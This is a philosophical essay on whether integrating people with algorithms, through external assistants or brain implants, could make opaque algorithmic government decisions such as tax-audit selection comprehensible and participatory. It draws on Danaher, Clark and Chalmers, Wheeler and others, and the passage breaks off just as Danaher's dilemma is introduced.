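# Human-machine integration as a response to opaque algorithmic decisions

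## The problem of opaque decisions and the proposal to join people to algorithms

Human-machine integration joins a person to a computing system so closely that the two work as a unit. The connection can be loose, as when someone relies all day on a software assistant, or physical, as when surgeons place electrodes in a patient's brain and connect them to a computer. Surgeons do this for medical reasons, but some writers in philosophy and law have considered integration for a political reason. Governments and firms now make many decisions using algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that a computer runs, and often nobody can follow the reasons behind the result. If engineers cannot make such systems simple enough to understand, perhaps people could change until they can understand them.

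In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher presented integrating humans with machines as the last and most speculative of four ways to keep people involved in government by algorithm. Danaher, then a lecturer in law at Galway in Ireland, doubted that any of the four would work alone. His paper is a useful starting point because he explains what integration is meant to achieve.

### The tax case

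Tax collection is one of Danaher's examples, and it raises most of the questions about integration. Suppose a tax authority runs a system that compares every return with bank records and earlier returns and scores the risk that the taxpayer has understated her income. Each day the system flags 10,000 returns, and an officer looks at each one and decides whether to open an audit. The taxpayer finds out from a letter, which may ask for documents or tell her that her refund is on hold.

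Although the daily figure is invented, the practice is real. In the United States, machine-learning models (programs that derive their own rules from past data) score millions of tax returns for the risk of non-compliance, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025. Its inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help select work for the agency's staff. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no record of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*.

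Staff are the scarce part of the arrangement. If 100 officers shared the 10,000 flagged returns over an eight-hour day, each return would get a little under five minutes. Giving each return an hour would take 1,250 officers. *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026) reports that just over a quarter of the IRS's tax examiners and revenue agents resigned or lost their jobs in 2025. The agency made more than 4,000 hires in 2026, but *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) found its headcount mostly unchanged. *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (FedScoop) reports that one IRS official told government auditors the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it may no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

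### Opacity and secrecy

A taxpayer who asks why the system picked her return may get no answer. This may be because the IRS keeps its selection criteria secret so that evaders cannot work around them. Such secrecy is a choice that a legislature could reverse. A decision system is opaque, by contrast, when people cannot follow its reasons even if nothing is kept secret.

Writers on the subject often use "opacity" for more than one problem. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three: deliberate secrecy by firms or states, the public's lack of technical training, and the difficulty that comes with machine-learning methods and the scale at which they run. Danaher used her distinction in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), an introductory article for SCL that opens with a fictional story in which a bank refuses him a home loan. The bank relies on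 a score from an outside company, and the bank's staff do not know what lowered it. Publishing the code would end the secrecy. Most applicants could not read it, though an independent expert might read it for them. But if machine learning had produced the scoring rules from training data, even the programmers might be unable to explain the low score.

Philosophers of science had already met this difficulty in computer simulation. Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008) gave a definition that much later work depends on. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) explains an epistemically relevant element as a step or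 state that the agent could cite to explain another step or the final output. A large simulation runs through so many steps, so quickly, that no person or group could in practice reproduce them.

Under this definition, opacity is always relative to a person. Zednik points out that people involved with the same system need different kinds of knowledge. An engineer at the tax authority may need to know which internal variables to adjust, while the officer wants to know what is suspicious about a particular return, and the taxpayer wants to know what she is suspected of doing.

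The stronger definition also shows why anyone would consider changing people. If a process is opaque because of human limits, a person with different capacities might be able to follow it. However, Zednik takes Humphreys' "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limits on time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools for explaining a system could let people follow it without altering anyone's brain.

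Humphreys' definition is too strict to support a complaint against a government, since hardly anyone knows *all* the relevant elements of even an ordinary bank transfer. Danaher uses a coarser distinction from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. A system is interpretable if someone can put the factors behind its results into human language, and non-interpretable if those factors are too complex for that. A rule such as "Flag anyone in a cash business whose deductions exceed half of his income" is interpretable, while a neural network that combines thousands of weak signals usually is not. The network's developers choose its general design and learning procedure, but training sets the numerical values inside it, and these interact in ways that are very hard to trace even for someone who can see them all. Danaher adds in a footnote that engineers tend to call a system interpretable when trained colleagues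 can interpret it, which he thinks is insufficient for political purposes.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, observes that neither the users nor the engineers of large language models can follow the steps to an output in real time, but he holds that bureaucracies have always been opaque too and that governing has long partly meant managing this ignorance. A reader, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to find out afterwards why an office acted as it did. Schliesser did not rule out that language models will become easier to audit. Still, the difference matters in the tax case, because somebody can question a human inspector even though the taxpayer may not know his reasons.

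### Danaher's argument

Danaher calls this kind of government *algocracy*, a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and thereby structure and limit how people can act and take part. He uses the word neutrally. It does not refer to computers seizing power, and he thinks algocratic systems can have many good qualities. He builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, who distinguished organisation by algorithms from organisation by prices (a market) and by rules (a bureaucracy).

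Danaher worries about legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people through its decisions. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results, while others consider only features of the procedure itself, such as whether those affected could understand it and contribute. Danaher prefers a mixed view, because either standard alone permits things that few would accept. For example, if only results counted, officials could treat witnesses cruelly whenever doing so made the verdict more accurate.

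He models his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to reject. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), Estlund lists three claims: political judgements can be true or false; a few people know the truth about them much better than others; and this knowledge is a strong moral reason for those few to hold power. Together they lead to epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) notes that many democrats have tried to deny that there are political truths, or that anyone knows them better than anyone else. Estlund finds neither denial conclusive and instead attacks the step from knowledge to power. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he compares the expert with a doctor, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from the doctor's skill. He asks anyone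 who claims to rule by expertise, "what makes you boss?" He argues that people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and that a justification for coercing them must be acceptable from every point of view that is not disqualified, for example by being vicious.

Danaher's move is to put a computer system where Estlund had a wise elite. A tax authority that prefers its algorithm because the algorithm finds more evasion is favouring it for the sort of reason that epistocrats give for favouring the wise. The people who live under the system may then be unable to obtain its reasons in a form that they can assess. The argument runs:

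1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise is a moral claim, which Danaher supports with theories like Estlund's, which hold that reasons for coercion must be accessible to the people coerced. The second is largely factual. He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so that unrelated products lie side by side. Workers know this is done for efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public offices will develop in the same way, beginning with systems that are fairly easy to follow.

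Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as moral equals requires that they can scrutinise the factors that produce a decision and engage with them critically. Knowing the system's purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders, is therefore not enough. He does not ask for a very fine-grained understanding, but he does not specify how much detail is enough, which leaves the standard rather loose. The tax case suggests a reasonable reading. The taxpayer should be able to learn that the system reacted to a mismatch between her declared income and a payment that a client reported, and to reply that the client reported it wrongly. She does not need to know the numerical weight of the mismatch.

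Danaher thinks engineers could in principle build systems that allow this, but that it would be very hard in practice. Secrecy laws protect commercial and government interests, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new algorithm builds on others by different teams, so the useful result comes from the whole collection. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* lists a small existing example of such layering, an IRS tool that weighs the outputs of several machine-learning models to flag possible fraud before a person reviews the case. Danaher is also not reassured by the idea that programmers hold the real power. They may not understand the systems either, and if they do, they are an elite of the kind that worried Estlund.

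The second premise is less convincing when applied to some people than to others. Inspectors who chose returns by hand did not consult taxpayers, so taxpayers had no part in the decision for an algorithm to take away. The loss is clearer for the inspectors, who used to have their own reasons for opening an audit, and for anyone who later hears a taxpayer's appeal and needs those reasons.

Even if the argument succeeds, it identifies a drawback of these algorithms without settling whether their benefits outweigh it. Danaher does not recommend that governments dismantle them. Tax evasion deprives public services of money, revenue agencies are short of staff, and software can find connections between sets of financial data that officials would miss. Zarsky had argued that automation might also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this, because bias can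 enter when programmers turn a task into code, but he thinks careful design might reduce that bias. He therefore looks for ways to keep people involved without giving up the systems.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into those that select targets and use force only on a human command (human *in* the loop), those that act under the oversight of an operator who can override them (human *on* the loop), and those that act with no human input or supervision (human *out of* the loop). Danaher applies these terms to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects targets for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it sorts the data continually and issues recommendations or even summonses by itself, and officials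 choose whether to carry them out. With humans out of the loop, machines handle the whole process.

His middle case is not quite clear, because if nothing happens until an official acts, her action seems to be a required step. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but she can stop or change them. In the tax case, an officer is in the loop if each audit needs her signature to begin, and on the loop if letters go out automatically unless she intervenes.

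Neither position guarantees much protection. Baum and Laux point out that an official who approves everything without exercising judgement is still in the loop, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. An officer with five minutes per return and no explanation of why the system flagged it has little to go on except the flag. Danaher similarly argues that people in or on the loop may be poorly equipped to second-guess non-interpretable systems.

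### Four ways to keep people involved

*Human review* is the most ordinary of Danaher's four responses, and European law already contained a version of it when he wrote. His main doubt is that people cannot review a system they cannot interpret. Even if the law allowed only interpretable systems, ordinary citizens and courts would still depend on experts to explain them, so the threat of epistocracy, or rule by experts, would replace the threat of algocracy. He grants that people already defer to experts, but sees no reason to value this dependence.

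*Biomedical enhancement* means using drugs, stimulators or implants to improve the capacities people use to acquire knowledge. Danaher proposed it in 2013 as a way to make public decisions more legitimate. He now objects that people enhanced to match or slightly exceed the best current human performance would still be far behind a system that processes billions of data points. Enhancement might reduce the differences between people, and so help counter epistocracy, without making the algorithm easier to follow.

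Citizens' own monitoring devices would let people watch the authorities in return. Advocates such as the inventor Steve Mann call this *sousveillance*, or watching from below. Danaher objects that cameras and recorders collect data without explaining anything. A taxpayer who recorded every meeting with the tax office would have good evidence of how its staff behaved but still wouldn't know why the system flagged her.

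*Partnership with algorithms* is meant to supply the missing explanation, and Danaher divides it by where the algorithm is.

In a **non-integrative partnership**, each person has a personal algorithm that stays outside the body, like a private AI assistant. The taxpayer's assistant might examine the audit notice, compare her return with others and tell her what probably caused the flag. Danaher wrote when such assistants were still a near-future prospect, but chatbots that answer tax questions are now common. One of his doubts is that large organisations hold the data that make such analysis powerful, and most people would have to trust whoever built their assistant. He also expects people to defer to their assistants. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen's account of chess teams made up of people and computers, in which top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the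 computer too often. A taxpayer who accepts whatever her assistant tells her is obeying a second algorithm in addition to the one that flagged her return. Danaher considers the reply that the assistant might count as part of her own mind, but finds it an unpromising basis for a political solution.

In an **integrative partnership**, the person's body or brain incorporates the algorithm or the device that runs it. Prosthetic limbs are a beginning, but Danaher says that integration would have to reach thought itself and let a person understand the world, in a sense, as the algorithm does. He calls this fanciful, whether it involves neural prosthetics or copying minds onto computers. He also sees a problem that better engineering would not solve. An implant that merely preserved the person might not help her understand the tax system, while one that linked her to everyone and everything in it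 might leave no individual whose participation needed protecting.

Whether a device is inside or outside the body may matter less than this division suggests. Baum and Laux call a person and a machine hybrid when the content of the person's judgement depends on the machine's way of representing things. If she could have reached the same judgement independently, the two are only working side by side. Their example of a hybrid is a surgeon who sees hidden tissue through an augmented-reality display, with nothing implanted. A tax officer who has worked with risk scores for years could similarly come to judge returns in the model's terms. Baum and Laux warn that this dependence erodes the independence that effective oversight requires. The warning applies more strongly to a device in the brain, because its purpose would be to make the connection closer.

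Danaher concludes that the most viable hope is to combine review with enhancement, perhaps including some form of partnership. A legal requirement of reviewability would limit public bodies to systems that the most able people can understand. Enhancement would then bring many more people up to that level, so that review did not hand power to a few experts. This is a more modest task for technology than helping people keep pace with algorithms that had no such limit. Danaher is still pessimistic because, although the legal half may be relatively easy, someone would have to develop the enhancements in time, distribute them beyond the rich, and teach people how the systems work.

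### Two tests, and the evidence that bears on them

Danaher's first premise yields two tests for any proposed integration. The test of **comprehension** is whether the person can examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. This requires knowing more than the decision's general purpose, but not every computation. The test of **participation** is whether the person's own judgement can change the result. An officer with full power to cancel audits but no idea why the system proposed them passes only the participation test. A taxpayer who receives a complete list of factors but has no appeal passes only the comprehension test. A device that doubled the number of returns an officer cleared in a day could fail both.

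Nobody has joined a tax officer's brain to an audit algorithm, so all the evidence about what would happen is indirect. Philosophical argument can clarify what would count as understanding or taking part, and can show that a plan would fail even if engineers carried it out perfectly, but it cannot establish that anyone could build the device. Measurements of how fast a brain takes in and sends out information indicate limits on what an implant could do while the person still has to do the thinking. Controlled experiments can show whether pairing a person with an algorithm improves the person's judgement or replaces it, but they mostly use algorithms outside the body, so any conclusion about implants is an inference. Trials and case reports describe small numbers of patients whose implants treat illness or restore lost abilities. They provide evidence of how living with a device affects a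 person's sense of being the author of her actions, but very little about whether it would help her understand a tax office. Surveys record what people say they would accept, often of devices they have never used. Legal texts set out who has a right to an explanation or a review, but they do not show whether officials respect that right.

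## Philosophical arguments: does an algorithm that is part of the mind become understood?

If an algorithm were part of a tax officer's mind, perhaps nobody would need to explain it to her, because its workings would be part of her own thinking. Danaher raises this possibility when he discusses assistants outside the body, and he rejects it within a page. It deserves more discussion because it is the most direct philosophical argument that joining a person to an algorithm would produce comprehension, and it applies equally to a device in her brain.

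### The extended mind thesis

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that tools outside the head can be literal parts of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. To see whether a shape will fit, a player can imagine it turning, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers also describe a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as quickly as the button does. They think the implant's operation would plainly be part of her thinking. The button does the same job, and they argue that its position outside her skull can't rule it out, because whether the mind ends at the skull is the question in dispute. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking inside someone's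 head counts as thinking wherever it happens. Later writers call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend their argument from mental processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked to 51st Street, although nothing in his brain would have been different.

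The reasoning is functionalist. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, including how it combines with a person's desires to produce action. On this view, it doesn't matter what the state is made of, so ink could play that role as well as neurons.

Only some of what a person looks up becomes a belief in this way. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are unsure whether the last feature is essential, since people may acquire some beliefs without considering them. They also allow that one person's beliefs might be partly stored in another person, such as an accountant.

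### From extension to understanding

Clark and Chalmers were not writing about opaque decisions, but a defender of integration could build on their work. Suppose the officer's algorithm is always available and she relies on it as readily as on her memory. The argument would run:

1. A process outside the brain is part of a person's mind if it plays the role of a mental process.
2. The algorithm plays such a role for the officer.
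3. When part of a person's mind works something out, the person understands it.
4. So when the algorithm works out that a return is suspicious, the officer understands why.

This argument is attractive because nobody would have to simplify the algorithm. It also makes surgery look unnecessary. By the parity principle, software on her desk counts as part of her mind if an implant she uses in the same way does. Clark and Chalmers accept that a faster connection may make thinking more efficient, but they deny that speed determines whether someone has a belief. So a phone might be enough if the argument works, and moving the same algorithm into her brain won't save the argument if it fails for the phone.

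The weak point is the claim that people understand whatever part of their mind works out. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two components of the case for extended minds. One concerns processing, as when someone always relies on a calculator, and the other concerns particular beliefs, as with Otto. Otto can read the sentence in his notebook, but an officer who uses a neural network receives only a score, say 91 out of 100, and cannot see the network's internal values. By Clark and Chalmers' conditions, she may well believe that the return is high-risk, but she cannot retrieve or examine the reasons for that belief. Nobody ever consciously accepted those reasons, because training produced them.

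### Danaher's calculator and the hidden parts of ordinary thought

Danaher makes two replies to the idea that an assistant could extend its user's understanding. The first is that a disputed theory of mind is a poor foundation for solving a political problem. This is sensible advice to governments, but it leaves open whether the theory is true. In his second and more important reply, he grants that a device might be part of someone's mind, but argues that legitimate participation requires *conscious* understanding of the rational basis for a decision, and that the extended mind thesis gives no reason to expect this. When he uses a calculator for a complex operation, he does not consciously represent and understand the steps, and he sees no reason why other computer processes would be different.

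Clark and Chalmers largely agree with him about consciousness. They find it far from plausible that consciousness extends outside the head in their examples. Their thesis is about the large part of mental life that is not conscious.

Critics can also object to Danaher that people are unaware of how they retrieve a memory or produce a sentence. Michael Wheeler adds, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, that the brain does much of its categorising and reasoning without the person noticing. If understanding a decision required awareness of every process behind it, human inspectors would not understand their own decisions, and no tax office would ever have been legitimate.

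Danaher doesn't need to demand so much, since his standard concerns the factors behind a decision rather than every computation. A tax inspector doesn't know how her brain recognises the digits on a receipt, but she can still say that a supplier's receipts have consecutive numbers even though their dates are months apart. The taxpayer can then answer that the supplier had no other customers that winter.

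For the same reason, the calculator is not a very good example for Danaher. An officer who adds up twelve monthly payments on a calculator doesn't know what its circuits do, but she still understands the total. She knows which numbers she entered and what addition is, and she could check the sum by hand. With an opaque network, she knows neither which entries on the return mattered nor what rule connects them to the score. So I think his conclusion holds for opaque algorithms, but for a slightly different reason from the one he gives. It holds because the user lacks access to the factors, and merely being unaware of the steps would not matter.

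Hunches are a harder case, because an experienced inspector may sense that something is wrong with a tax return without being able to say what. Her mind does resemble the network in this respect, but the resemblance doesn't help the case for integration much. Danaher notes that experts may know more than they can tell, and treats this as one of the problems with rule by experts. A tax office could let an inspector follow a hunch when choosing where to look next, and still require her to state a reason before she demands money.

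### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

A device can feel like part of its user without becoming any easier to understand. This is confusing because people use the word "transparency" for two things, as Andrada, Clowes and Smart explain in *Varieties of Transparency*. *Reflective transparency* means that people can see into a system and understand such things as its data, algorithms and effects. *Transparency in use* means that a tool drops out of its user's attention, so that she sees through it to the task. Calls for transparent AI usually concern the first kind, but they are often vague. Andrada and colleagues point out that in 2019 a European Commission expert group made transparency one of seven requirements for AI without defining it further.

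The idea of transparency in use comes from philosophers who studied first-person experience. Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter thinks about the work rather than the hammer. Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind person who feels the pavement at the end of her cane, not the cane pressing on her hand.

Electronic devices can disappear in the same way. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, describes experiments in which blind people wore a camera connected to a grid of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. Those who controlled the camera could soon judge the number, size and position of objects and reach out to pick them up. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations and perceived the objects instead. Some could deliberately feel the vibrations again, but they then stopped perceiving the objects.

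Wheeler notes that either kind of transparency can occur without the other. An engineer may fully understand a broken machine that keeps interrupting her work, while a fluent user may have no idea how her machine operates. Practice with an opaque algorithm could therefore make it transparent in use without making it any better understood. Practice may even make understanding less likely, because inspecting a system requires attention, and a fluent user's attention is elsewhere. She may also miss changes in herself. Andrada and colleagues give the example of satellite navigation, which can alter people's ability to find their own way. A tax officer might similarly fail to notice that she was losing the ability to judge a return without its score.

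### Wheeler's case for keeping smart tools noticeable

Interface designers often aim for tools that users don't have to think about. Wheeler argues that this is risky when the tool contains AI, because neural networks sometimes classify things differently from people. In one experiment he cites, researchers altered some pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, but a network trained to recognise cars stopped classifying them as cars. Designers can add such pictures to the training data, but Wheeler expects other odd errors to remain. A user who is paying attention to the tool might catch a strange classification. If she has stopped noticing the tool, the error may affect how she treats other people before she realises anything is wrong.

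Wheeler then turns to the extended mind, several of whose defenders hold that a tool must be transparent in use to be part of its user's mind. A smoothly absorbed network would meet that condition, so it would be at least partway to being part of the officer's mind. Its odd classifications would then be among her unconscious beliefs, and other people could presumably judge her for them as they would for any other unconscious belief. She would take on the algorithm's mistakes without gaining its reasons, which is nearly the reverse of what the defender of integration wanted.

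His remedy is a tool that draws some attention without interrupting the work. He compares it to music that people listen to, unlike the "muzak" that companies once played to keep workers at a steady pace, which the workers heard without listening. Spoken directions from a map application are closer to what he wants, because a driver can hear each instruction and doubt it while still driving.

Wheeler's later paper uses the example of a device that clips onto a supermarket trolley. Lights show how far a product has travelled and whether it is organic, and a face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers said the device did not disturb their shopping, though it slowed them down. They checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy. Wheeler takes the slowing as a sign that they were ready to assess the device's information. This is modest support, since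 reading any extra display takes time and he only imagines a version that uses machine learning.

He also admits that designers may be unable to show a network's reasoning, because nobody knows why many trained networks classify things as they do. In that case, a noticeable tool lets the user compare its output with her own judgment and reject it. This helps with participation, but she may never learn what produced the output.

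### Absorbing an algorithm responsibly

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, think people can absorb AI tools and still protect themselves from the tools' errors. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind user. Suppose an early version fails to mention doors. A user called Amna keeps walking into them and has to think about the device constantly, so it never becomes transparent, in the sense of dropping out of her attention. Many unreliable tools will fail to become transparent for the same reason. Amna might also learn to trust EarSpeak when it names something and to draw no conclusion from its silence, which would let her use an unreliable device reliably.

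Rare faults are more dangerous. Another user, Saira, has relied on EarSpeak for months without thinking about it when it begins to miss tables. She knows where her own kitchen table is, so the device's silence there conflicts with what she knows and draws her attention back to it. Naeem and Hauser compare this with glimpsing a lion on a dark city street and immediately doubting your eyes. They say that a person has *epistemically integrated* her way of using a tool when that way of using it is reliable and she is in a position to notice if it stops being reliable. A tool can be part of someone's mind without this safeguard, and they think Wheeler is right to fear that situation.

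A user can reach this position by learning when and why the tool is reliable. Opacity makes this harder, since even the developers may not know why a network succeeds. She can also reach it by using the tool for a long time in varied situations, until its outputs are so connected with her other knowledge that a failure feels wrong. Experts should get there sooner. If a surgical AI suggests cutting a vein that a cardiologist knows she must protect, she will suspect the AI. Naeem and Hauser therefore want only specialists to use specialist systems, and they want devices to report their confidence and fail conspicuously. They also accept that AI prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable, so they are closer to Wheeler than their paper's title suggests.

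Learning from long use would be harder in a tax office than in a kitchen. When the system flags an honest taxpayer, the audit may reveal the mistake. When it clears an evader, nobody opens an audit, so the mistake stays hidden. Officers would therefore get practice at noticing wrongly flagged taxpayers, but very little at noticing missed evaders.

A person can become good at sensing an algorithm's errors without understanding how it works. Saira can tell that EarSpeak has missed the table without knowing why. An officer with the same skill could notice that a flag is wrong but still be unable to explain why the algorithm raised a correct one.

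### Must a tool disappear to become part of the mind?

Part of Wheeler's argument depends on the claim that a tool can be part of the mind only if it is transparent in use. If this is right, designers who keep a tool noticeable also keep its errors from becoming the user's own beliefs. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, argue that transparency in use is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to be part of a mind. They compare asking whether a notebook belongs to Otto's mind to asking whether a component belongs to any other mechanism or merely influences it from outside. Scientists ask such questions about astrophysical mechanisms, where nobody's experience of using the mechanism could be relevant. Smart and colleagues suggest that transparency helps explain why people are willing to credit someone like Otto with a belief.

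Other critics point to Tetris, where players look at the blocks they are turning. If turning a block on the screen is part of a player's thinking, then a tool can be part of the mind while its user attends to it.

Hauser and Naeem, in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, defend the requirement by refining it. The important question is whether a person's use of the tool *depends* on her being aware of it. A scientist watching her own brain activity on a monitor would be aware of her brain as an object, but her use of it to think would not depend on that awareness. A beginner with a calculator does depend on being aware of it, because she has to think about which buttons to press, while a practised user intends to find a sum and then grasps it.

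Hauser and Naeem's practised user fits Danaher's point rather well, since she apprehends only the answer. The dispute affects whether a noticeable tool's errors could count as its user's own. It has little bearing on comprehension, because on either account a component can belong to someone's mind without her knowing how it works. Wheeler's practical advice also holds if Smart and colleagues are right, because an officer is better off noticing a bad classification whether or not it was ever part of her mind.

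### Responsibility and trained judgement

A user does not obviously deserve blame for the mistakes of an absorbed algorithm. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss "AI-extenders", which are AI devices that carry out substantial mental tasks as part of their users' thinking. One of their examples is a taxi driver who has learned a city entirely through a navigation app, and who is very competent with the app but nearly helpless without it. Because the app does not act independently, they treat driver and app as one extended agent rather than two collaborating agents.

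Their other cases are thought experiments about plausible devices. In one, Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch learns to warn him that an attack is coming and suggests calming actions, and his behaviour improves. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he now deserves less credit, because self-control takes less effort, or the same credit, because his intentions were always good. On their view, a person is responsible only if she can grasp moral reasons and control her behaviour in light of them. A device can strengthen or weaken these abilities, and so change whether someone is responsible at all.

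They also separate the question of whether a device is part of a person's thinking from the question of whether it is part of her as a responsible agent, which Wheeler's argument does not distinguish. The second depends on such things as whether she is in control or whether something is manipulating her. Suppose the tax officer's employer chose the algorithm, gave her five minutes for each return and told her nothing about the factors. Saying that the algorithm's mistakes are hers because it is part of her mind would shift the blame to someone with little chance of detecting them. The taxpayer would have a person to blame but still no explanation.

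Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more hopeful about what a user can do without an explanation. They write mainly about soldiers but mean the argument to apply in other fields. They compare the operator of an opaque system to an animal handler, who cannot see into an animal's mind but learns from subtle cues what it is doing and is likely to do next. An operator can get to know a system in a similar way, learning where it performs well and when it is near its limits.

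They attach strict conditions to this. People should not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters and they have at least a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. They also describe judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. A commander may be justified in handing some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise have too little judgement left for the rest. An understaffed tax office looks similar, but the staff shortage also leaves officers less time to get to know the system.

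This kind of skill could make an officer's participation more than a formality, because she would have good grounds when she overruled the system. But Wood and Rebera value human judgement partly because nobody can fully reduce it to rules. An officer might know that a score is untrustworthy but be unable to say how she knows. The taxpayer would then face an opaque system supervised by someone who struggled to explain her own reasons.

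### Two tax officers

Suppose a café owner declares sales of $60,000, while his card company reports $75,000. The extra $15,000 belongs to a neighbouring stall whose card payments he took during a street festival. The tax system gives his return a score of 91 out of 100, mainly because of this mismatch.

The first officer has absorbed the algorithm through a device, perhaps glasses or an implant, that gives her a faint signal whenever she reads a risky return. After a year she no longer notices the signal, and the café's return just looks suspicious. She searches for a reason, settles on a large deduction for repairs, and writes to the owner, who sends the builder's invoices. The return still looks wrong to her, because the repairs had nothing to do with the score. She sincerely believes she has explained her decision, but the owner has answered the wrong charge and nobody has mentioned the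 festival.

Suppose a software update introduces a fault that affects one return in a hundred. If 100 officers share 10,000 returns a day, each sees about one faulty score, which could be in any trade. Naeem and Hauser's safeguard would work only when something else the officer knew contradicted the score. A veteran who had audited hundreds of cafés might catch some of these errors, but a new recruit would probably catch very few.

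The second officer consults the algorithm after reading the return herself and finding nothing wrong. The score of 91 surprises her, so she knows that her assessment differs from the system's. If the system also lists the $15,000 mismatch, she can ask the owner about it, hear about the festival and check with the stallholder. She and the owner can both examine the reason, and her judgement can change the result. If the system gives only the number, she can defer to it or overrule it, but she can't tell the owner the reason for the score. In either case she needs more time than the first officer, and five minutes may not be enough.

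Keeping the tool separate lets the second officer tell her own reasons from the system's. Whether she can learn the system's reasons depends on how engineers built it, and integrating it more deeply into her mind would not change that. If they can express the factors in a form she can consciously consider, a screen can show them to her, and an implant would at most deliver them faster. If the factors are too many and too interconnected for any human to consider, an implant would have to expand what she is able to think. This is the ambitious form of integration that Danaher described, in which a person understands the world as the algorithm does, but the extended mind thesis does not show how to achieve it. Even if it worked for the officer, the café owner and the judge who heard his appeal would need the same change, or they would have to trust her account.

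## Philosophical arguments: would there still be an individual to take part?

The café owner and the judge would not have to trust the officer's account if they had changed in the same way she had. But Danaher thinks a change deep enough to let everyone follow the system might leave no separate people to take part in its decisions. Whether he is right depends partly on how large the change would have to be, which he examines using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Agar.

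### Modest and radical enhancement

Modest enhancement (Agar also calls it "moderate") raises people's abilities to the best current human level or slightly beyond it. Radical enhancement gives them abilities that no human can have at present. A drug that gave every tax officer the memory of the best one would be a modest enhancement, while an implant that let an officer remember every return in the country would be radical.

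Danaher applies the distinction to his 2013 proposal for biomedical "epistemic enhancement". The proposal covered moral as well as theoretical knowledge, which he still sees as an advantage. If officials bring unconscious prejudice into a decision whenever they overrule an algorithm, an enhancement that weakened the prejudice and improved their reasoning might let them stay involved without making the results less fair. But he reads the proposal as a call for modest enhancement, so he doubts that it would help with opaque systems.

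To see why, suppose an average officer can weigh five factors at once, the best officer can weigh nine, and the tax system combines 4,000. A modest enhancement then lets every officer weigh ten. No officer has to defer to the best one any more, but the system still combines 400 times as many factors as any of them can weigh.

Counting factors is crude, because people often understand many details by grouping them. If the 4,000 signals mostly measured three things, such as unreported card income, inflated deductions and late filing, an officer could follow the system without enhancement. Danaher's objection applies to systems that nobody can summarise like this without losing the real reasons for the score.

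### The dilemma of integration

For those systems, Danaher considers three radical options. Engineers might replace the brain with neural prostheses, electronic parts that do the work of brain tissue. They might upload a mind from a brain to a computer. Or they might link people's consciousness to the network of connected devices that collects data about the world, so people could grasp the data and the processes that search it for patterns. He associates this last idea with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hopes that human intelligence will spread until everything in the universe feeds into it.

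Danaher's objection to these options takes the form of a dilemma. He states it in a single paragraph, and it can be set out like this:

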